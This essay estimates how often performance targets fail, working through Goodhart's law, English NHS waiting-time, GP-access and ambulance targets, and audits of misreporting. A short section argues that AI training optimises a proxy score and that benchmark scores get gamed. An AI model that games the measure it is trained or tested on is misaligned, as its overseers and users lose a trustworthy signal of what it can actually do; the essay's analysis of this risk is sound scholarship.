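# How often do performance targets fail? Estimating a base rate from the institutional record

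## What a base rate of target failure is and why one is wanted

A performance target is a set level of a measured quantity, and the people or organisations that reach or miss it receive a reward, a punishment or a place in a public ranking. Governments set targets for hospitals, ambulance services and schools, but they usually have to set them on a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the actual goal. For example, a ministry cannot count good schooling, so it counts examination passes.

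A proxy rarely matches its goal exactly. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, a paper on what happens when people compete over measured results, gives two practical reasons. Time is limited, so long-term outcomes arrive too late to be included in the measure. Resources are also limited, so a standardised test, for example, can have only so many questions. The mismatch makes gaming possible, which means raising the measured result in ways that do not serve the goal. Gaming need not break any rule. Gaming by entering false data is called misreporting.

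Britain's target for seeing a family doctor (a general practitioner, or GP) is an everyday example. Meade and Brown explain in *Improving access for patients* (2006) that, from April 2004, every patient was supposed to be able to see a GP within 48 hours and some primary care professional within 24. A practice received a payment if it could show its local health board that it met the standard. This is a small case of pay for performance, which means paying health care providers partly by their results on set indicators.

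The goal was prompt care, and the proxy was whether patients saw a GP within two days of asking. A practice could improve its result by offering more appointments, or by refusing to take bookings more than two days ahead, so that every appointment it gave fell within the limit, however many times the patient had already rung. Ward, in *The patient will see you now*, describes patients who wanted to book a week ahead but had to call back nearer the day, which left them unable to plan time off work. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter named Diana Church complained about this on television to the prime minister, Tony Blair, who replied that he was "absolutely astounded", according to HSJ (2005), a health service trade journal.

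Estimates of how common this was differ. *Too few GPs real cause of appointment chaos* (Public Finance, 2005) reports that 30 per cent of the 117,000 patients surveyed by the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator in England, could not book more than two days ahead. The local bodies that oversaw general practice reported that about 99 per cent of patients were getting their appointment in time, but 12 per cent of patients told the commission that they had not. In the west of Northern Ireland, Meade and Brown found that 53 of the 54 practices with a booking system let patients book more than two days ahead, and that all 59 practices in the area had collected the payment. Their figures came from practice managers, who, they concede, may have overstated how flexible they were. The evidence from Wales is less clear. In *The effect of the new GMS contract on GP appointment provision*, Edwards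 and Neal (2008) found that 93 per cent of the practices that answered their survey reported meeting the access target, and 60 per cent had offered more open-access slots, or fewer bookable ones, since the new contract. They left open whether patients were any better off.

### Three claims inside Goodhart's law

People usually explain stories like this one with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in 1975. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had kept a stable relationship with it, and that these quantities became unreliable once the banks targeted them. Goodhart wrote that such regularities "tend to collapse" under pressure for control. By 1996 the tendency had become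 a rule. In *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, Hoskin wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and thought the law seemed inescapable. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording a year later in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities.

That wording can have at least three meanings: that every target fails, that most targets fail, or only that targets can fail. Hoskin's "every" is the strongest claim. Goodhart's "tend" is closer to "most", at least if one reads a tendency as a frequency. *Building less-flawed metrics* is closer to "can", since it credits metrics with improvements in business, medicine and education while also noting the highly publicised failures. In conversation, people tell a story that proves targets can fail and then, without noticing the shift, reason as though most of them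 do.

In numerical terms, the claims are that the share of targets that fail is 100 per cent, more than half, or more than zero. One well-documented failure is enough to show that it is more than zero, but even a thousand failures show nothing further unless we know how many targets there were. If fifty notorious cases come from sixty targets, failure is the normal outcome. If they come from six thousand, it happens less than 1 per cent of the time, yet the accounts of the fifty cases would read the same. A clear success should refute the claim that every target fails, but a defender can always reply that the gaming has not come to light yet. Answering that reply requires some idea of how much gaming escapes notice, so testing this claim also depends on frequencies.

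Mathematics clarifies what the strongest claim could mean, but it does not solve the problem. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe one effect that they consider unavoidable. If the measure *M* is the goal *G* plus a random error, choosing the cases with the highest *M* favours high *G* but also large positive errors, so *G* predictably falls short of *M*. If *G* and the error are independent and follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same spread, a case that scores 2 on the measure has an expected *G* of 1. The measure exaggerates, but the expected *G* is still above average, so choosing by the measure beats choosing at random. The law holds for every inexact measure in this sense, but the effect is too mild to call failure.

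Whether pushing harder on a measure does damage depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the gap's distribution, or how often very large gaps occur, is critical, with long tails making damage more likely. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and a strong one when it is harmful. Their proof assumes that the gap and the goal are independent, an assumption that Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) remove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the gap and the goal have light tails, but they construct an example with a heavy-tailed gap in which over-optimisation occurs. These results don't establish how many waiting-time or examination targets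 have dangerous gaps, which can only be learned by examining the targets themselves.

### What a base rate needs

This frequency is a base rate, the share of cases in a specified class that have a specified property. As the doctors' appointments show, an investigator has to decide a lot before calculating it.

A base rate requires a definition of the property being counted, which here is failure. A practice that stops taking bookings more than two days ahead has gamed the target, but patients with urgent complaints may still be better off, so it is not obvious that the target has failed. The cause is not always clear either. Hamish Meldrum, who led the GPs in the British Medical Association, told Public Finance that the booking trouble came from a shortage of doctors. A base rate also requires a reference class, the set of cases to count, which might be access targets for GPs, all health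 targets, or every public programme with a numerical target. The unit of count must be chosen too, since the English 30 per cent is a share of patients, while the Northern Irish figure of 1 in 54, or about 2 per cent, is a share of practices. A count of whole targets would treat the entire affair as a single case. Finally, there must be a way to detect failure, and the English returns are a warning, since officials and patients gave different accounts of the same service.

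An investigator first has to decide what counts as a failure, because failures can't be counted until that is settled. The investigator then has to settle how to detect failures, because the method affects every count.

### The missing figure for the English health service

If a ready-made base rate existed anywhere, it would probably be for the English National Health Service (NHS) in the early 2000s, because scholars, auditors and a parliamentary committee all examined its targets. From 2001 the Department of Health published a star rating for each NHS organisation, a single score that summed up about 50 kinds of targets. Managers with poor scores faced public shaming and a higher risk of dismissal. By the middle of the decade the system covered about 600 organisations. In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) called it "targets and terror" and took its reported successes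 seriously. For instance, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in a hospital emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004.

What Bevan and Hood wanted to know was how much of the improvement was genuine. They divided health care providers into four types. "Saints" report their own shortcomings unprompted. "Honest triers" do not volunteer bad news but do not fiddle the figures either. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's aims and game the targets when they have reason and opportunity, and "rational maniacs" reject those aims and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. A system of targets, on this account, assumes that saints and honest triers make up a substantial part of the population, with the gamers and maniacs a minority, and that the targets themselves will not turn many of the honest into gamers. (The assumption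 has an escape clause. If the well-measured part of the work is large enough, gaming cannot do much damage whoever the providers are.)

The argument therefore depends on a proportion, and Bevan and Hood said they could not supply it. Nobody had systematically audited the figures, although many of them came from the same organisations that the ratings judged. Central units ran some checks for completeness and consistency, but evidence of gaming was "largely serendipitous and haphazard", emerging through anecdote or when an inquiry happened to find it. Bevan and Hood could give examples of all four types but could not accurately estimate how providers were distributed among them. They returned the Scottish verdict of "not proven" on whether the honest types predominated. They added that a suspicious reader might see the lack of audit as deliberate, since a government that looks hard for gaming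 puts its own successes in doubt.

Reported results could not fill this gap because, as Bevan and Hood point out, a target reported as met is compatible with four situations, which look the same from the centre. All may be well. The organisation may have done the measured work properly but neglected unmeasured work. It may have met the target in a way that defeats the purpose, like the practice with the closed diary. Or it may have missed the target and altered the data.

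Later in the same article, Bevan and Hood write that a "significant minority" of units seem to have practised reactive gaming, from 7 to 33 per cent in the studies they quote. The low figure matches a spot check that found deliberate misreporting at 3 of 41 hospital trusts, and the high one matches a study that found "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance trusts. These were different organisations under different targets, and each investigation looked for one sort of gaming. The range is better than nothing, but it cannot be used as an estimate of the share of gamers among 600 organisations, and Bevan and Hood do not use it that way.

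So the number was missing for one of the best-known cases of gaming. In medical research, the standard remedy for evidence that turns up by accident is the systematic review, in which researchers search for and assess all the studies on a question by rules they fix in advance. This keeps a notorious case from getting more weight than its evidence deserves. However, a review cannot recover failures that no study looked for.

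### Why people who argue about AI want the number

A base rate is useful to anyone deciding whether to set a target, especially because the alternatives to targets also have well-known problems, as Bevan and Hood stress. People who argue about the risks of AI want one too, because engineers train a machine-learning system by adjusting it to do better on a numerical score. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* concludes that deep learning, the dominant form of machine learning, is by definition a process in which a measure is the target, and that AI therefore makes the risks of optimising metrics worse. Manheim and Garrabrant argue similarly that these effects matter more as more power goes into optimising the proxy, which in their view makes them especially critical for AI.

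Sceptics about AI also cite the law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their systems, and argues that once developers optimise for a benchmark, its score increasingly measures the optimising rather than the underlying ability. The two camps draw very different conclusions from the same saying, and how far it supports either depends on which of the three claims it stands for. If most targets fail, someone who knows only that an AI system's makers trained it on a proxy already has some reason to expect trouble, provided that a rate from human institutions carries over to machines. If targets merely can fail, that person has to find out more about the system first.

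## What counts as a target failing

People call a target a failure both when a manager has found a way round it and when patients have died because of it. A count that combined these cases would be hard to interpret. Most complaints about targets fall into one of five grades, ordered from weak to strong by how much damage to the goal they imply.

### Five grades of failure

The weakest complaint about a target is that some gaming occurs. One documented case is enough to prove it, but disproving it would mean checking everyone who works under the target. What counts as a case depends on the definition of gaming. Bevan and Hood use the word for any subversion of a target, including letting work slide where no target applies. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, reserve it for making measured performance look better than it is, and call the neglect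 of unmeasured work effort substitution. It is better to count the two separately, because the evidence of neglect lies outside the measured figures.

Misreporting is a more specific charge, that the recorded data are false. The evidence has to come from a second record of the same events, such as case notes or a patient survey, or from a pattern in the figures that honest recording could not produce. A mismatch between two records isn't enough, because it could also come from carelessness. Auditors who checked hospital waiting lists found errors far more often than deceit. Misreporting is the most dishonest item on the list, but it ranks low because falsifying a patient's waiting time may not change the care the patient receives.

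To detect effort substitution, an investigator needs data on work that the target left out, preferably from before and after the target was introduced. Bevan and Hood cite an example from a 2003 parliamentary committee report. A major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients, without needing to falsify anything, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

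A more general complaint is that the measure stops tracking the goal, which is closest to what Goodhart's law asserts. Showing this requires a separate measure of the goal and a comparison of how the two changed once the target was in place. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes Marques and colleagues, who studied English hospital records from 2006 to 2009. They found that official waiting times fell drastically but total waiting time in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before they joined the official list. A weak link between measure and goal proves less, because the two may never have been related. For example, Bevan and Hood cite research that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care, but this does not show that the target weakened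 the link.

The strongest complaint is net harm, meaning that the goal would have been better served without the target. Showing this requires an estimate of what would have happened without the target, from either a comparison group or a model. The 25 eye patients are evidence of terrible harm, but judging net harm also requires counting any new patients whose sight the earlier appointments saved.

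A target that fails by one grade may not fail by another. It can do net harm without any gaming if honest staff pursue a badly chosen measure, and gaming can be common under a target that does a lot of good.

None of the five covers a target that changes nothing. If the measure and the goal both stay where they would have been anyway, the target has wasted effort, but Goodhart's law has not operated, because there was no gain in the measure for the goal to fall behind. In the hospitals that Marques and colleagues studied, by contrast, the measure moved but the goal did not. A study that finds no effect may also have been too small to detect one. If its margin of error includes both a large benefit and a large harm, "no significant change" does not show whether the target helped, harmed or had no effect.

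### What can lie behind a met target

The four situations that Bevan and Hood identify behind a met target correspond to these grades. If all is well, no grade applies. Neglecting unmeasured work is effort substitution, and meeting the target in a way that defeats its purpose is gaming without false data. Hiding a missed target is misreporting if somebody invented the figures, but Bevan and Hood also include managers who exploit an ambiguous definition. That counts as gaming, not misreporting, because a manager who chooses a convenient start time when the rules leave it open has not recorded anything strictly false.

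These situations can be told apart only with further evidence, which differs in each case: data on the neglected work, an inspector who watches what staff do, or a second record of the times. The list also doesn't distinguish targets that worked from targets that had no effect, since a hospital that would have done equally well without a target counts as "all is well". None of the situations amounts to net harm by itself, because that depends on whether the losses outweigh the gains.

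### The four-hour target

The English target for emergency departments is a good test of the grades because many people have studied it. The NHS Plan promised that by 2004 no one would wait more than four hours from arrival to admission, transfer or discharge. Ministers later allowed for clinical exceptions, and from January 2005 the requirement was 98 per cent of patients, as Locker and Mason (2005) explain in *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments*. The requirement dropped to 95 per cent in 2010, but *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* notes that the health service had not met it nationally since July 2015.

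Hospital managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that fell below 95 per cent in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, more than twice the $140 it received for an average emergency patient (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*).

Official returns for 2004/05 showed that 96 per cent of patients were dealt with within four hours. Bevan and Hood report that the figure in a patient survey for the same year was 77 per cent. Large-scale misreporting could explain the gap, but so could errors in recording or recalling times. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found weaknesses in how departments recorded time, and most of their computer systems were older than the targets. Patients in pain may also misjudge how much time has passed.

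If patients overestimate their waits by a steady amount, the improvement could still be real, so comparing gains is more useful than comparing levels. The surveyed share rose 8 points, from 69 per cent in 2002/03 to 77 per cent. The official share rose 19 points from 2002, so by that measure patients confirmed less than half of the reported gain. However, in the official figures for 2002/03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals) had already reached 90 per cent. From that starting point, the official rise is roughly as large as the one patients reported. We therefore cannot tell from the survey how much of the gain was genuine.

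The timing of departures from A&E is more revealing. Bevan and Hood cite Locker and Mason's finding that departures peaked at the four-hour mark, though less sharply than ambulance response times did at their own limit. The peak was still there in 2011–13, when more than 10 per cent of patients left in the last ten minutes before the deadline, as Gruber and colleagues show in an article for the economics website VoxEU. But Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* describes some trusts in 2007–08 that dealt with most patients quickly and had no such peak.

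A peak at the deadline shows that the deadline affected what staff did, but the peak looks the same whether they hurried to treat patients or recorded false times. Deaths are easier to interpret because staff can't speed them up to meet a target, as they can with discharges. CHKS (2016), a company that analyses hospital data, counted over 300 deaths that emergency departments had recorded in the 239th minute and fewer than 25 in the 241st, so some of those times are probably false.

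Bevan and Hood list five gaming responses to the emergency targets, including the peak. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that hospitals widely drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. This may have delayed ambulances for other seriously ill people, and Bevan and Hood point to a fatal case. A related target required hospitals to give emergency patients a bed within 12 hours of admission, so staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

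Some of these tactics are worse than others. Extra staff presumably gave patients better care during that period, and misled the government only about the rest of the year. Cancelling operations is effort substitution, and the ambulance queue defeats the purpose of the target outright. Edwards and Black (2023) add that patients moved to "decanting units" to stop the clock could wait longer for treatment. Other losses would not show up in waiting-time figures. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care; a review study* mentions research in which trainee doctors missed the chance to practise skills such as complex stitching, because departments under time pressure passed the patients who needed such work to other specialists.

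### Looking for dysfunction in all 155 trusts

Stories like these prove that gaming occurred, but not that it was common enough to matter. Kelman and Friedman used data from all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006 to test for the harmful side effects, both effort substitution and gaming, that critics had suggested for the waiting-time target. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the suggested effects. They also discussed when to expect dysfunction.

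Kelman and Friedman's result is the best evidence against the view that the target was mostly a sham. It does not contradict the stories, though. One case is enough to show that gaming occurs, and a few hospitals could keep ambulances waiting outside without changing the national figures. National hospital data are also unlikely to capture a trainee's lost practice. But given this result, a collection of bad cases does not justify the conclusion that hospitals in general responded badly.

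### Estimating what happened to patients

Neither the stories nor the waiting times show whether patients were better off. This is hard to estimate because the target applied everywhere in England, leaving no comparison group, and there was no systematic data on waits before 2004. Gruber and colleagues therefore used bunching, a technique from tax research that uses the pile-up of cases at a threshold to infer what people would have done without the threshold.

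Their data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments from April 2011 to March 2013. They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval after arrival. The counts follow a fairly smooth curve except for a spike just before the 240-minute deadline and a shortage after it. They excluded the counts from 180 to 400 minutes, where the deadline seemed to matter, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. The part of this curve that crosses the gap is their estimate of when patients would have left without the deadline. They reasoned that the target moved patients from one side of the deadline to the other without changing how many came, so they chose the upper limit of 400 minutes to make the surplus before the deadline match the shortage after it.

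Comparing the actual departures with the curve gives the time saved. Gruber and colleagues estimated an average saving of 19 minutes for patients in the affected stretch in their 2018 working paper, and 21 minutes in their 2019 revision and 2023 article. The saving was 59 minutes for the smaller group of patients who left within four hours only because of the target.

The next step is harder. Patients who leave just before four hours are unusually likely to go to a hospital ward, and there are two possible reasons. Sicker patients tend to stay longer in the department, so moving some of them forward raises the admission rate before the deadline even if doctors treat everyone as they would have done anyway. Gruber and colleagues call this the composition effect. Doctors may also admit a patient whom they would otherwise have watched for longer and sent home, which is the distortion effect.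 To separate the two, they calculated the rate that composition alone would produce:

expected rate = *ρ* × *A* + (1 − *ρ*) × *B*

Here *A* is the estimated rate for patients who would have left between three and four hours anyway, *B* is the estimated rate for those who would have stayed past four hours, and *ρ* is the share of patients in the first group. The distortion effect is the actual rate minus this expected rate.

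The admission rate was 4.6 percentage points above the expected 37.9 per cent, an increase of 12 per cent. Procedures and days spent in hospital did not rise significantly, so Gruber and colleagues suspect that many of the extra admissions were "placeholders" to stop the clock. If so, this was gaming on a national scale, in later years than Kelman and Friedman studied. Payments for each patient's care over 30 days also rose by about $129, or 5 per cent.

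The expected death rate within 30 days was 2.9 per cent, and the actual rate was 0.4 percentage points lower, which is the 14 per cent reduction in all three versions of the paper. A year after the visit, the death rate was still 0.3 points lower, but this was a reduction of only 3 per cent because the expected rate had risen to 9 per cent. The absolute benefit shrank little, although the one-year estimate is less than twice its standard error. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* translates the benefit into about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The institute is not an independent check, since Hoe and Stoye both worked there.

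### Objections to the estimate

The most serious objection is that doctors may have hurried the healthier patients. The calculation assumes that the patients they hurried were no healthier than those who stayed past four hours, which Gruber and colleagues call "restrictive" in VoxEU. If doctors moved patients with better prospects first, deaths before the deadline would look low for a reason unrelated to speed. Gruber and colleagues argue that doctors in a hurry know too little to choose this way, and they ran the same calculation on characteristics that a target can't change. They found no significant difference in patients' ages or in the share who had come by ambulance, and only a half-point difference in the share of women. The patients' risk of death, as predicted from age, sex and ambulance arrival, also matched. But those three characteristics together explain only 6 per cent of the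 variation in deaths, and a doctor at the bedside can see much more, so the check is reassuring but not conclusive.

The deaths at minute 239 suggest that some of the times in the spike are false, but Gruber and colleagues give evidence that limits how much falsification there can have been. They point out that 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two points in 2011/12, and argue that these hospitals would surely have altered a few more records if it were easy. They add that admissions and costs also jump at the deadline, which false times alone would not explain. False times would exaggerate the 21 minutes. Their effect on the mortality estimate is less obvious, but moving deaths to before the deadline would, if anything, make the target look less beneficial.

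The fall in deaths, which others may find implausibly large for a 21-minute cut in waits, is easier to believe because waits fell by 59 minutes for patients moved under the four-hour limit. The more severe the diagnosis, the more the target cut waits and the more deaths fell, while extra admissions were no more common among severe cases. On days when wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about as much. Both comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, caused the fall, though Gruber and colleagues call them only suggestive. Some outside support comes from a study of five million admissions in 2016–18, described in Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*. It found a higher death rate from five hours onwards and one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for a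 bed. That study is observational, and many of those waits were longer than the ones the target cut. *Who breaches the four-hour emergency department wait time target?* says the effect on clinical outcomes in England is debated.

The estimate also covers less than its headline suggests. It compares emergency departments with how the same departments would have performed without the deadline but with the staff, money and computer systems that the target had brought. It counts only patients who reached the emergency department, so it leaves out people waiting at home for an ambulance that is stuck outside a hospital and patients whose operations the hospital cancelled. Within the department, doctors made time for patients near the deadline by taking it from new arrivals with long stays ahead of them, though Gruber and colleagues found no sign that patients with short stays lost out.

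### Which grade is serious

The base rate of "serious" failure depends heavily on how bad an outcome must be to count. The four-hour hospital target failed if any gaming counts as failure, but it succeeded if only net harm does, and on the best available estimate it saved thousands of lives a year.

If we counted any gaming as serious, the failure rate would be close to 100 per cent and of little use, because almost every target that covers hundreds of organisations will have at least one gamer. The argument for counting it is that gaming may spread. Bevan and Hood fear that honest managers will learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start to game as well.

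Misreporting is a useful criterion because two competent auditors should usually agree on whether it occurred, and because once some figures are false, it is hard to trust the rest. But the criterion ignores scale. A target that transforms a service would count as a failure if a few records were altered, just as it would if the figures were invented wholesale.

Effort substitution can do real harm, as it did to the eye patients, but it is also partly what targets are for. A government that sets a target for emergency waits wants hospitals to put more effort into reducing them, and that effort usually has to be taken from other work. The substitution counts as a failure only when the lost work was worth more than the gain.

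The grade of failure closest to Goodhart's claim is that a measure has stopped tracking its goal, so a government relying on it can no longer tell what is going on. But tracking comes in degrees. A measure that exaggerates an improvement by a third still reflects a real improvement, so this grade needs a threshold for how poor the tracking must be.

Someone deciding whether to set a target most needs to know whether it will do net harm. But few studies make the comparison needed to establish this, so if failure meant net harm, most targets would be classed as unknown. That definition also would not count an expensive target as a failure if its entire gain was fake, as long as nobody was worse off.

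The most useful definition combines the last two. A serious failure occurs when gaming or effort substitution cancels most (more than half) of the reported gain, or when the target does net harm. Anyone who uses the term should state which of the two they mean. The threshold of half is a convention, but it matches the ordinary meaning of "most" and is less open to argument than "substantial".

### A coding rule

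Two people who read the same evidence about a target should reach the same verdict if they follow these steps.

1. Before looking at results, write down the goal as the people who set the target stated it, and the outcome that will stand for that goal. Judge the target and not the measure, a distinction that Hamblin and Shuker (2021) call vital, since hospitals need to measure waits in any case.
2. For each of the five grades, enter "yes" if there is evidence of the kind that the grade requires. Enter "no" only if somebody looked for the problem with a method that could have found it. Otherwise enter "not tested". For gaming, misreporting and effort substitution, one well-documented case outweighs a study that found nothing on average.
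3. Enter "gain cancelled" if an independent measure confirms less than half of the reported improvement over the same period, and gaming or effort substitution explains the shortfall.
4. Enter "net harm" only if the chosen outcome is worse than an estimate of what would have happened without the target, by more than the margin of error.
5. If neither the measure nor the goal changed, enter "no effect", which is not a failure.
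6. If the evidence supports opposite answers, prefer whatever includes an estimate of what would have happened without the target. If that does not settle the matter, enter "disputed".

For the four-hour target, the rule gives the following codes.

| Question | Code | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does some gaming occur? | Yes | Patients held in ambulances outside hospitals |
| Are data misreported? | Yes, extent unknown | Deaths recorded at minute 239 |
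| Does effort leave unmeasured work? | Yes, extent unknown | Operations cancelled during the measuring period |
| Has the measure stopped tracking the goal? | No | Deaths fell most where waits fell most |
| Is most of the gain cancelled? | Disputed | Patient surveys, which give opposite answers from different starting points |
| Is there net harm? | No | 14 per cent fewer deaths within 30 days |

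The last code depends on the assumption about which patients doctors hurried. If that assumption were wrong, the entry would change to "not tested" rather than "yes", because doubts about a benefit are not evidence of harm.

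## What is counted as one case: audits of hospital waiting times

The coding rule gives one verdict for a whole target, but auditors usually examine something smaller. They open patients' files, recalculate the figures a hospital has reported, or judge whether its managers acted honestly, and any of these can be the unit of count. A national waiting-time target is one programme that covers millions of patient records and a few hundred organisations, each of which reports several separate figures, or indicators. Auditors in Britain audited waiting times repeatedly and did not always count the same thing, so their findings show how much the unit matters.

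### Nine trusts out of 300

In July 2001 the National Audit Office named six English hospital trusts that had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, and in December it named three more. Accountancy Age's *NHS waiting lists 'manipulated'* (2001) reports that the adjustments affected some 6,000 patients over about four years. *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting-lists* (2002) reports that Nigel Crisp, the chief executive of the health service, condemned the managers responsible but pointed out that they came from nine trusts out of 300, or 3 per cent. Crisp also compared the number of patients affected with the five million people who have an NHS operation each year. On that basis, the adjustments affected about 0.03 per cent of patients over the four years, a hundredth of the share of trusts.

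The 3 per cent is a minimum, because it counts only the nine trusts whose adjustments had come to light. The National Audit Office wanted the Department of Health to seek assurances from the chief executive of every trust. It also wanted a closer look at any trust where more than 10 per cent of patients were "suspended" from the list and more than 2 per cent had waited over a year. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, thirteen trusts met both conditions, and one of them, in Bath, was already under investigation.

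In other respects, 3 per cent may overstate the problem. Junior staff following established procedures made some of the adjustments, so perhaps not all nine trusts set out to deceive. The trusts also made their adjustments over different periods. According to another answer in Hansard (2002), those at St Bartholomew's and The London ran from 1996 to November 2000, but those at Stoke Mandeville only from August 2000 to January 2001. A count for an average month would therefore be below nine.

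In the National Audit Office's *Inpatient and outpatient waiting in the NHS*, 20 per cent of the consultants (senior hospital doctors) who answered a survey said that in 1999–2000 they had frequently treated patients out of clinical order, either to shorten their list or to stop someone waiting more than 18 months. This practice games the target without falsifying data, and it seems to have been far more common than doctoring lists. But the figure cannot be converted into a share of trusts, because these consultants could be a few in every hospital or nearly all of those in a fifth of hospitals.

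Some misreporting would have happened even without the targets of the time. *Space, place and (waiting) time* (Sheard, 2018) recounts that government surveys in the health service's first decades occasionally found hospitals that had manipulated their waiting-list statistics. The share of trusts that misreport is therefore not quite the same as the share that misreport because of a target.

### Forty-one spot checks

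After the nine cases, the Department of Health asked the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, to check waiting-list figures hospital by hospital. Its auditors visited 41 trusts between June and November 2002. They found deliberate misreporting at three trusts and inaccurate figures at 19 others that had not tried to manipulate them, according to Public Finance's *NHS managers fear waiting list witch-hunts* (2003). The three trusts are 7 per cent of those visited, which matches Bevan and Hood's low figure. In total, 22 trusts, or 54 per cent, had unreliable figures. When the unit is the indicator rather than the trust, 30 per cent of the waiting-list figures were inaccurate.

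Counting every trust with something to improve would give a higher percentage. Public Finance reports that the commission held up just three of the 41 trusts as beacons of good practice, which leaves 38, or 93 per cent. This is a very loose standard, and the commission did praise particular practices elsewhere, such as the Wirral's open record of every change to its patient system.

| What the auditors counted | Unit | Share |
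|---|---|---|
| Patients on the lists that nine trusts adjusted | Patient | About 0.03% |
| Trusts known to have adjusted their lists | Organisation | 3% |
| Trusts that misreported deliberately | Organisation | 7% |
| Doctors who often treated patients out of clinical order | Consultant | 20% |
| Inaccurate waiting-list figures | Indicator | 30% |
| Trusts with inaccurate figures, deliberate or not | Organisation | 54% |
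| Trusts other than the three models of good practice | Organisation | 93% |

All seven figures describe waiting lists in the same health service within a few years of each other. Four of them use the organisation as the unit, but they range from 3 to 93 per cent because they count different properties.

The 7 per cent is the relevant spot-check figure for misreporting, since most of the other errors look like incompetence or bad equipment. Digital Health's *Poor IT Systems Contributing to NHS Waiting List Errors* (2003) quotes the commission as finding computer problems at over half the sites, including one system that was 20 years old. Some merged trusts were running computer and paper lists side by side. The acting head of the Institute of Healthcare Management called most of the inaccuracies "more a case of cock-up rather than conspiracy", though she was speaking for the managers. Disciplinary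 action followed in the three deliberate cases (Hansard, 2003), but the former chief executive of one of the trusts denied any deliberate attempt to mislead.

Forty-one trusts is also a small sample. The 95 per cent interval for 3 cases in 41 (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts) runs from roughly 3 to 19 per cent. The earlier figure of nine trusts in 300, or 3 per cent, is near the bottom of that range, so the two results are compatible. The interval assumes that the commission chose its trusts at random, which it may not have done for a spot check. If auditors went first to trusts already under suspicion, the share in the whole country was probably lower, although any deceit they missed would raise it.

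### Eight minutes for an ambulance

Bevan and Hood's highest figure for gaming, a third of organisations, came from ambulance services. The English target was to reach 75 per cent of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement discovered that staff at one service had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) describe a later reanalysis to check whether every other service had done the same.

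The number of calls at each response time should decline unevenly as the times get longer, with no jump at eight minutes. Where a trust's figures did jump there, the analysts fitted a line to the number of calls at each time between 7:01 and 8:00. They used the line to predict the number of calls between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the record. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual number fell outside the prediction's 95 per cent range. There were fewer calls than predicted just after the deadline, presumably because somebody had moved calls to just before it.

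This method can raise false alarms and miss real manipulation. One trust had a spike at every minute because staff rounded the times they entered by hand. The method cannot detect when a service relabels a late call as less urgent. Staff at many trusts alleged that this happened, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once. The share of emergency calls that trusts put in category A varied fivefold, so there was ample scope for relabelling.

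The Independent's *Ambulance trusts 'give false 999 figures'* reports that when inspectors had visited 28 of the 32 trusts, they had concerns about the data from half of them. The published figure was a third. Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003) reports that the alterations had raised recorded performance by between 2 and 6 per cent, while Bevan and Hamblin put the improvement since 1999 at up to 20 per cent. A trust that had improved by 20 per cent and altered its figures by 6 would have invented less than a third of its gain. That is misreporting but not a serious failure, which would mean cancelling most of the gain. A trust that had improved by only 10 per cent with the same alteration would be a serious failure, so the third of trusts that altered times probably includes both kinds.

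A Department of Health audit in 2006 found misreporting at six of the 31 ambulance trusts, or 19 per cent. Public Finance's *Trusts misreported response times* (2006) says that some had started the clock late or changed a call's category to suit the time achieved, but the auditors also blamed unsynchronised clocks. At least three of the six had also altered their times in the earlier inspections. Wiltshire, one of the worst offenders in those inspections, was not among the six, but a later audit found that its control room had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Adding Wiltshire makes seven trusts, or 23 per cent.

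### No dishonest trusts in Scotland

The English scandal led Scotland's First Minister to ask for a review of every Scottish trust. Audit Scotland's *Review of the management of waiting lists in Scotland* (2002) reported no evidence of systematic or deliberate irregularities, but it did find inconsistent practice. For example, some staff dated a patient's wait from the day they updated the list instead of the day of the doctor's decision, which was up to 20 days earlier.

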